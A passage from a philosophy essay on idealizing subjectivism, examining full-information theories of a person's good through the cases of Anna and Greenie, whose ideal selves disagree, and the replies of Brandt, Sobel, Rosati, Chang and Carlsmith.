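We can find out what idealization contributes by varying the information and the rule separately. Suppose Anna knows everything relevant about both lives. If the rule is to follow the stronger attraction, she may go abroad. If the rule is to put commitments to particular people before personal projects, she stays. Her information is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rule. Likewise, we got three different rankings in Francene's case without adding any information.

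Even if the rule is still that commitments to people come first, the verdict changes when Anna learns that her father has already arranged to live with his sister and would like her to take the post. Going abroad would no longer break her commitment. But information mattered in the same way for Clippy, when it turned out that machine A was broken. The rule and the facts about her father can explain the new verdict without any appeal to what an improved Anna would want.

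In conflicts like Anna's, the verdict therefore depends mostly on the rule, so we have to ask where the rule comes from. If Anna already accepts it, her actual attitudes determine the answer and idealization only works out what they imply. If she would accept it only after some procedure, that procedure needs its own justification. A philosopher could also choose the rule for her because it seems reasonable, but then part of the standard for Anna's life would come from the philosopher, which a subjectivist can't be happy with.

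An idealizer might object that people seldom resolve conflicts by applying rules. Anna might walk home along the river one evening, thinking only about her decision, and find that the post no longer attracts her. She hasn't used a rule to choose between her attitudes, yet her change of heart seems to make staying the better choice relative to her. I think this is the best case for giving idealization a constitutive role. But we would not say the same if she had lost interest in the post after drinking a bottle of gin, so we are still relying on a view about which changes of heart count. Anna can supply that view herself if she trusts what she thinks on long walks, but this won't help if the same walk on a different evening would have left her wanting to go.

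## What to do when idealizations give different answers

Suppose Anna trusts the conclusions she reaches when she is calm and knows all the facts. She then has a procedure she accepts for choosing between the research post and her father. But there may be several ways of being calm and fully informed, and they may leave her wanting different things.

Between 1988 and 1995, four philosophers raised problems of this kind for theories that define a person's good by what she would want with full information. They were writing about well-being, but their arguments also threaten an account of reasons that relies on the same idealized person.

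### Taking in all the facts

Full-information theories start from the ordinary observation that new information sometimes seems to improve our attitudes. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged until learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused.

Richard Brandt turned this observation into a definition, which Velleman (1988) sets out and criticizes in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. For Brandt, a thing is good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, she repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that would affect her desires, drawing on the science of her day and publicly available evidence.

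Velleman objects that people always picture a fact in some particular way. Anna could learn what caring for her father involves from a timetable, a film of an ordinary day, or a story told from his point of view. All three could be accurate and cover the same events, yet the timetable might make her dread the work and the story might make her want to do it. In that case, there is no single thing she would want if she vividly pictured the facts.

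Brandt could require the agent to picture the facts in every possible way, but she would have to do this in some order, and the order might matter. Carlsmith has the same worry about novels and experiences, which could lead a person to quite different values depending on which came first. He thinks much of real life is like this. For example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, and you move to Delaware with her because of her job. Soon you are reading Seneca and spending your evenings with libertarians.

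Loeb's objections are more practical. *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's blog post summarizing this debate, reports that Loeb objects to limiting the information to the science of the person's day, because he thinks this makes her good implausibly relative. In 1840, for example, a patient might have been happy for a surgeon to operate with unwashed hands, because the science of the time gave her no reason to object, even though the operation would have been dangerous. Without the limit, though, she may need several lifetimes to learn enough, and her judgment could change with each thing she learns.

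An idealizer can reply that the imaginary person needn't have human limits. Loeb thinks the laws of psychology rule this out, but gwern answers that those laws describe only one of the many kinds of mind that physics allows. That seems right, but it only shows that such a mind is possible. Even if physics allows galaxy Joe, the idealized self Carlsmith imagines, Carlsmith still has to decide whether to listen to him.

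### The first kiss

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach unworkable. His argument starts from the fact that some things are hard to know without living through them. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), a blog post, uses the example of Vegemite. If you have never eaten it, you don't know what eating it is like, so you can't tell how much you should want to. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks becoming a parent can be like this too, and can also change what the person cares about.

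If reports aren't enough, the ideal adviser has to live the lives she compares. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses a theory with this added condition. Sobel's example of a first kiss shows why she can't meet it by living the lives one after another. An adviser who has already lived fifty lives has probably kissed many people, so in the fifty-first she can't find out what a kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

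Sobel also considers making the adviser forget each life before she starts the next, so that every first kiss really feels like her first. At the end she would recover all her memories and compare the lives. But a person's view of a life depends on when we ask her. The adviser might have loved the quiet years with Anna's father while living them, and found them suffocating when she looked back from a laboratory. Her final view is that of someone who remembers fifty childhoods, and it isn't clear why it should overrule the others.

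Sobel suggests that a fully informed adviser might go mad, or find ordinary human lives so poor that she would wish us dead. Gwern objects, with some justice, that this attributes human frailties to a being that needn't have any. Sobel's better point, which Murphy quotes, is that full-information theories remove limitations that help shape how we value things. A first kiss, for example, matters partly because the people involved are inexperienced.

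### Seeing every life from above

Rosati thinks the ideal of a bird's-eye view, from which a person could survey all her possible lives at once, draws us to full-information theories. She doubts that any single person could have such a view, because what someone can appreciate depends on what she is like. It may take a trusting temperament to appreciate a life of prayer and a suspicious one to appreciate a life of investigative journalism. It would be hard to describe someone who was both fully trusting and fully suspicious, and someone who was neither would miss what is good about each life. More memory wouldn't remove this obstacle, which comes from her character.

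Her other argument is about authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The fully informed adviser may be so different from Anna that Anna can reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should count.

Murphy compares this dispute to one about John Rawls, who based principles of justice on what people would choose in an imaginary situation. Some of Rawls's critics asked why the decisions of imaginary people should bind real ones, and Rosati raises a similar doubt about authority.

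Beaulieu (1997) defends full-information theories against one of Rosati's objections. Rosati says that these theories identify a person with her current motivations. Because a person's ideals may conflict with those motivations, Rosati argues, the theories can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. If Anna wants to become more patient, the idealizer already starts with that wish. But this reply doesn't settle how much the wish should count against Anna's impatience.

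### What the idealizer can say in reply

The simplest reply is to require less information. Murphy points out that a theory that does this might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Anna only has to compare two lives, and she already knows a good deal about both. But somebody has to decide how much information is enough, and different limits could favour different lives.

An idealizer can also deny that the adviser has to live each life. One reader of gwern's post compares Sobel's argument to the one about Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. The reader thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that seeing red would give her new information. Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis gwern describes, similarly thinks an adviser could assess lives from facts that can be put into words, because he doesn't see how knowing what something is like could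 be important to evaluating it. This is hard to accept about pineapple, where what it tastes like seems to be all that matters. It is more plausible about the lives of people who care mainly about what they achieve.

In reply, Stephen Campbell proposes in a master's thesis comparing lives two at a time and using points to break ties. The resulting ranking would be rough, but so is our ranking of ice cream flavours, and we can still use it. Gwern goes further and rejects the demand that the adviser never make a mistake, because no way of making moral decisions could meet it.

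These last replies work best if idealization only provides evidence. An experiment on a sealed Clippy misleads the observer if it points to a goal other than the one inside the casing. But if the adviser's response constitutes Anna's good, nothing else could make that response mistaken, so the idealizer has to say which of the adviser's responses count.

Another reader of the post suggests that we shouldn't expect an answer in every case. A good definition of baldness doesn't sort every head into bald and not bald, and a good theory of sentience might leave open whether insects are sentient. So if some of the advisers closest to Anna recommend taking the university position and others recommend staying, perhaps the two lives are incomparable. This keeps the theory from contradicting itself, but Anna still has to decide what to tell the university.

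### Greenie

Joshua Gert has suggested that subjectivists should find fewer cases like this than their opponents do. Love, knowledge and justice may have no common measure, but a person's desires could all be measured by strength on a single scale, and then there would usually be a best option. A case from the recent literature on idealizing subjectivism suggests that subjectivists should find more.

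Like most people, Greenie wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships. She also has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist on a tropical island or as a banker in Brussels who invests in green technology. She could also satisfy them as an eco-terrorist. She might love the planning, form deep friendships with other saboteurs, and feel that her life finally had a purpose.

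A realist can rule out terrorism because it is wrong to kill people and blow up their property. A subjectivist can't build that judgment into the idealization unless something about Greenie supports it, and we can suppose that her attitudes don't settle the matter. Terrorism isn't ruled out just because she has never thought of it, since if idealization can give someone a reason to try pineapple, it can also give Greenie a reason to try sabotage.

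We can describe her situation in two ways. In the first, a single ideal Greenie understands all these lives, finds them equally attractive, and wouldn't mind if the actual Greenie chose by tossing a coin. In the second, the actual Greenie has several ideal selves who disagree, though each has full information and consistent values. The conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist despises the conservationist for doing so little. None of them would accept a coin toss, since each thinks it could lead to disaster.

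Even a single ideal self may not regard the options as exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang has a well-known test for this. Suppose ideal Greenie ranks neither the reserve nor the bank above the other, and then the bank adds £500 to the salary. If the two options were exactly equal before, the extra money would make the bank better. It would be odd for £500 to settle a question about how to live, so the options probably weren't equal. Chang calls this relation being "on a par", and thinks it is a fourth way options can compare, besides one being better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other.

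Choosing the ideal self who has changed the least may not settle the matter, because there are several ways to measure change. We could measure it by how many of Greenie's present desires survive, by how strong they are, or by how long she has had them, and these measures may pick different selves. It is also unclear why we should prefer the smallest change, since we idealized her because her present attitudes might need correcting, and some people's attitudes need a lot of correction.

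### Three selves and three options

Suppose that Greenie has three ideal selves, who rank her options like this:

| Ideal self | Work on a reserve | Join the bank | Sabotage a power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservationist | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Banker | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Eco-terrorist | Middle | Worst | Best |

Carlsmith first suggests that the disagreement might disappear. With more time, more evidence and better ways of checking their thinking, Greenie's three selves might all come to favour the reserve, and then the choice of procedure wouldn't matter. If the banker were persuaded but the terrorist weren't, the disagreement would remain.

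We have little reason to expect different idealizations to converge fully. If the facts don't settle a person's ultimate ends, as followers of Hume think, more facts won't make the terrorist agree with the banker. Carlsmith also imagines that every version of him might fall for some seductive idea on the way to full information, whatever precautions they took. All his ideal selves would then agree, but he might still think something had gone wrong, and an idealizing subjectivist would find it hard to say what.

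**Accepting what all of them favour.** Carlsmith also suggests tolerating a good deal of indeterminacy and relying on whatever agreement there is. None of his remotely plausible ideal selves wants to torture cats or spend his money on eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do either. Greenie's three selves would likewise agree that she shouldn't take a job advertising oil. But they disagree about every pair of options in the table, with at least one self preferring each option.

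The reserve does better if it only needs the support of most of the idealized selves, since it beats each other option by two votes to one. It also wins if each self gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. The reserve then gets 4 points, the bank 3 and sabotage 2.

However, these results depend on how we count Greenie's ideal selves. The eco-terrorist could attack coal, oil or gas, and we could count these three versions of her as separate selves who agree about the options in the table. That makes five selves, and sabotage now beats the reserve by three to two. On points, the reserve and sabotage tie with 6 each, and the bank has 3. We have only described one of Greenie's possible futures in more detail, and we could reverse the result by doing the same for the conservationist. So "nearly all her ideal selves" has no clear meaning until we decide how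 to count them. Requiring unanimity avoids this problem, because extra copies of a self can't create or destroy unanimity, but it settles far fewer questions.

We could let Greenie choose between the reserve, the bank and sabotage. That would give us an answer, but we would still need to know whether her choice makes one option better relative to her or just ends the discussion.

### Choosing whom to trust

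On one version of this response, Greenie's ideal selves are candidates to be her trustee. She should obey the one she would choose if she knew about all of them. A trustee looks after her interests as the trustee understands them, rather than just carrying out her current wishes, because she may be badly informed. Greenie is completely free to choose among the candidates because they are all informed and consistent, so none has a prior claim on her.

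People already do something like this. A lawyer may turn down a partnership because she doesn't want to become the kind of person who would enjoy it. Others choose a role model and ask what that person would do.

It seems strange to let Greenie make the final choice when her judgment was what needed improving. The defence is that idealization has already removed the options that depend on false beliefs, so she is choosing only among lives that an informed and consistent version of her could favour.

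A more serious difficulty is that the proposal depends on whom Greenie would choose if she knew about all her ideal selves, and she doesn't. To know about them all, she would need something like the bird's-eye view that Rosati doubts anyone could have. Her choice might also depend on which ideal self she learned about first. If it did, her possible choices would conflict just as her ideal selves do, and the proposal would not give a definite answer.

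Carlsmith avoids this problem because he has in mind a choice that a person really makes, with whatever information she has. Using Chang's terms, he contrasts "passive" ethics, in which people try to discover and conform to a standard, with "active" ethics, in which they partly create it. Realists are passive about value because they think it is there to be found. Many idealizing subjectivists are passive too, but they try to find the verdict of an ideal self. In another essay, Carlsmith compares passive ethics, when practiced by people who reject realism, to making a map when there is no territory.

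Carlsmith argues that conforming to an ideal self can't be all there is to deciding what to do. Suppose that you should do whatever you would do with full information, and that you now have full information. Then you should do whatever you would do in exactly this situation, but what you would do is try to do what you should. To escape this loop, you have to decide without looking for a further standard. Carlsmith admits that the argument doesn't apply to every version of idealization. If the theory relies on desires that simply arise in you, you can notice what you want and stop there. But the argument does apply when people treat their ideal selves as authorities on what to choose, because at some point one of those selves has to choose for herself.

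A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith tells him that he can reject this self, even if every good idealization procedure leads to it. If he would become Voldemort under certain conditions, that is only one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

This goes too far if it means that a person can reject any ideal self without making a mistake. Suppose Greenie's ideal self has only worked out that the bank she admires secretly finances coal mines. If she ignores this, she will fail to get something she already wants. She is freer to reject an ideal self that has added something of its own, for instance by ranking wealth above wilderness when she had never ranked them. Her present attitudes leave that ranking open, and it is hard to see what in her would oblige her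 to accept it.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

One could object that if nothing makes the conservationist a better guide than the banker, Greenie might as well toss a coin. Chang takes this worry seriously because she thinks that if people had equally good reason to be in many different situations and ended up in one arbitrarily, the whole course of their lives would be arbitrary too.

Her own answer is that people can create reasons by committing themselves. When the reasons Greenie already has don't favour either the reserve or the bank, she can commit herself to the reserve, which gives her a new reason to work there. Similarly, a man might have been just as happy with someone else, but after twenty years his commitment to his wife is a good reason to drive across the country to see her.

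On Chang's view, commitment adds to the reasons a person already has, and it matters only when those reasons don't settle the question. Carlsmith needs choice to play a larger role, because he thinks people have to make creative choices throughout, including about which books, feelings and ideal selves to trust. He hopes to distinguish these from mere picking, such as a hungry donkey's choice between two identical bales of hay, and points out that someone making a creative choice isn't indifferent. He admits that he has no worked-out account.

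Greenie isn't indifferent, so her choice differs from a coin toss, but it may be just as arbitrary. Someone could pick a religion by opening a book at random and then care about it intensely. A subjectivist can reply that Clippy's goal is equally arbitrary and still sets the standard for Clippy. If Greenie makes protecting wild places central to her life, that commitment can set the standard for her in a similar way. An important difference is that the goal in Clippy's slot is fixed, while Greenie could change her mind tomorrow. Her choice has authority over her later conduct only if she has really committed to it, and a decision she makes on Monday and forgets by Wednesday looks more like a passing mood.

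### Could she choose wrongly?

Even if Greenie's choice sets the standard, she can still make several kinds of mistake. She might choose the conservationist because she thinks the reserve protects a forest, when it actually sells the timber. She might choose the banker on an impulse that goes against almost everything she cares about. Actual-desire theorists already allow for both kinds of mistake.

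Greenie can also go wrong after choosing. Suppose she commits herself to the reserve on Monday, moves house and makes promises to her new colleagues, then on Friday starts acting as the banker would have advised. The banker was one of her ideal selves on Monday, but an idealization of her on Friday has to start from her attitudes on Friday, which include her commitment and perhaps a strong wish to keep her word. She may switch if an ideal self who takes all this into account would still favour the bank. If only Monday's banker favours it, she goes wrong by following the advice of someone who is no longer one of her ideal selves.

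On this view, if she chooses the conservationist over the banker, the fact that the banker's life was better for someone like her would not be enough to make her choice wrong. That is a real loss for anyone who wanted our deepest choices to have right answers under subjectivism.

The eco-terrorist is harder to accept. If Greenie learns about her and feels this is what she has been looking for, the view implies that sabotage can become valuable relative to Greenie. Other people would still have every reason to stop her. But if Greenie's love of nature includes a settled horror of killing, or her friendships depend on respect for other people's lives, she has her own grounds for rejecting the terrorist. If she has no such concerns, a subjectivist is in the same position as with Caligula, and adding more ideal selves won't help.

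### Advisers without authority

Idealization still adds a lot even if ideal selves have no final authority. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and replay history with changes. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. It sees clearly how small a part of the world he is, and other people's lives are vivid to it even when he has forgotten about them. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

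He then lets the ghost copy itself, use any technology, talk to people from the past and future, and build a civilization. This ghost civilization can take as long as it likes before reporting what it values. If he treats the report as the definition of what is valuable relative to him, all the earlier problems return.

If the ghosts are only advisers, he can live with these problems. He can admire them where they are brave and compassionate, and try to see the world as they do, which often strengthens something he already values. He can also trust them to different degrees. At first he would readily defer to them. As they become stranger, he grows less sure whether they are still good relative to him, and he comes to think that answering that would be more like making a decision than discovering a fact.

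A reader of Carlsmith's essay asked whether idealizing subjectivism could serve as a temporary theory until we understand morality better. Carlsmith says he used to think of it somewhat like that. He reasoned that careful reflection is probably our best chance of finding value if value is independent of us, and is exactly what we need if value depends on what we would want after reflection. He is now less confident in this argument because it assumes that each person has a definite procedure that only needs carrying out.

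Advice can be useful without such a procedure. If every adviser Anna can imagine, from the devoted scientist to the devoted daughter, warns her that she would regret leaving without talking to her father, she has a good reason to talk to him first, because she wants to avoid that regret and their agreement is evidence that talking to him would help. If they disagree about whether she should go, each can still tell her something about the life she would be choosing.
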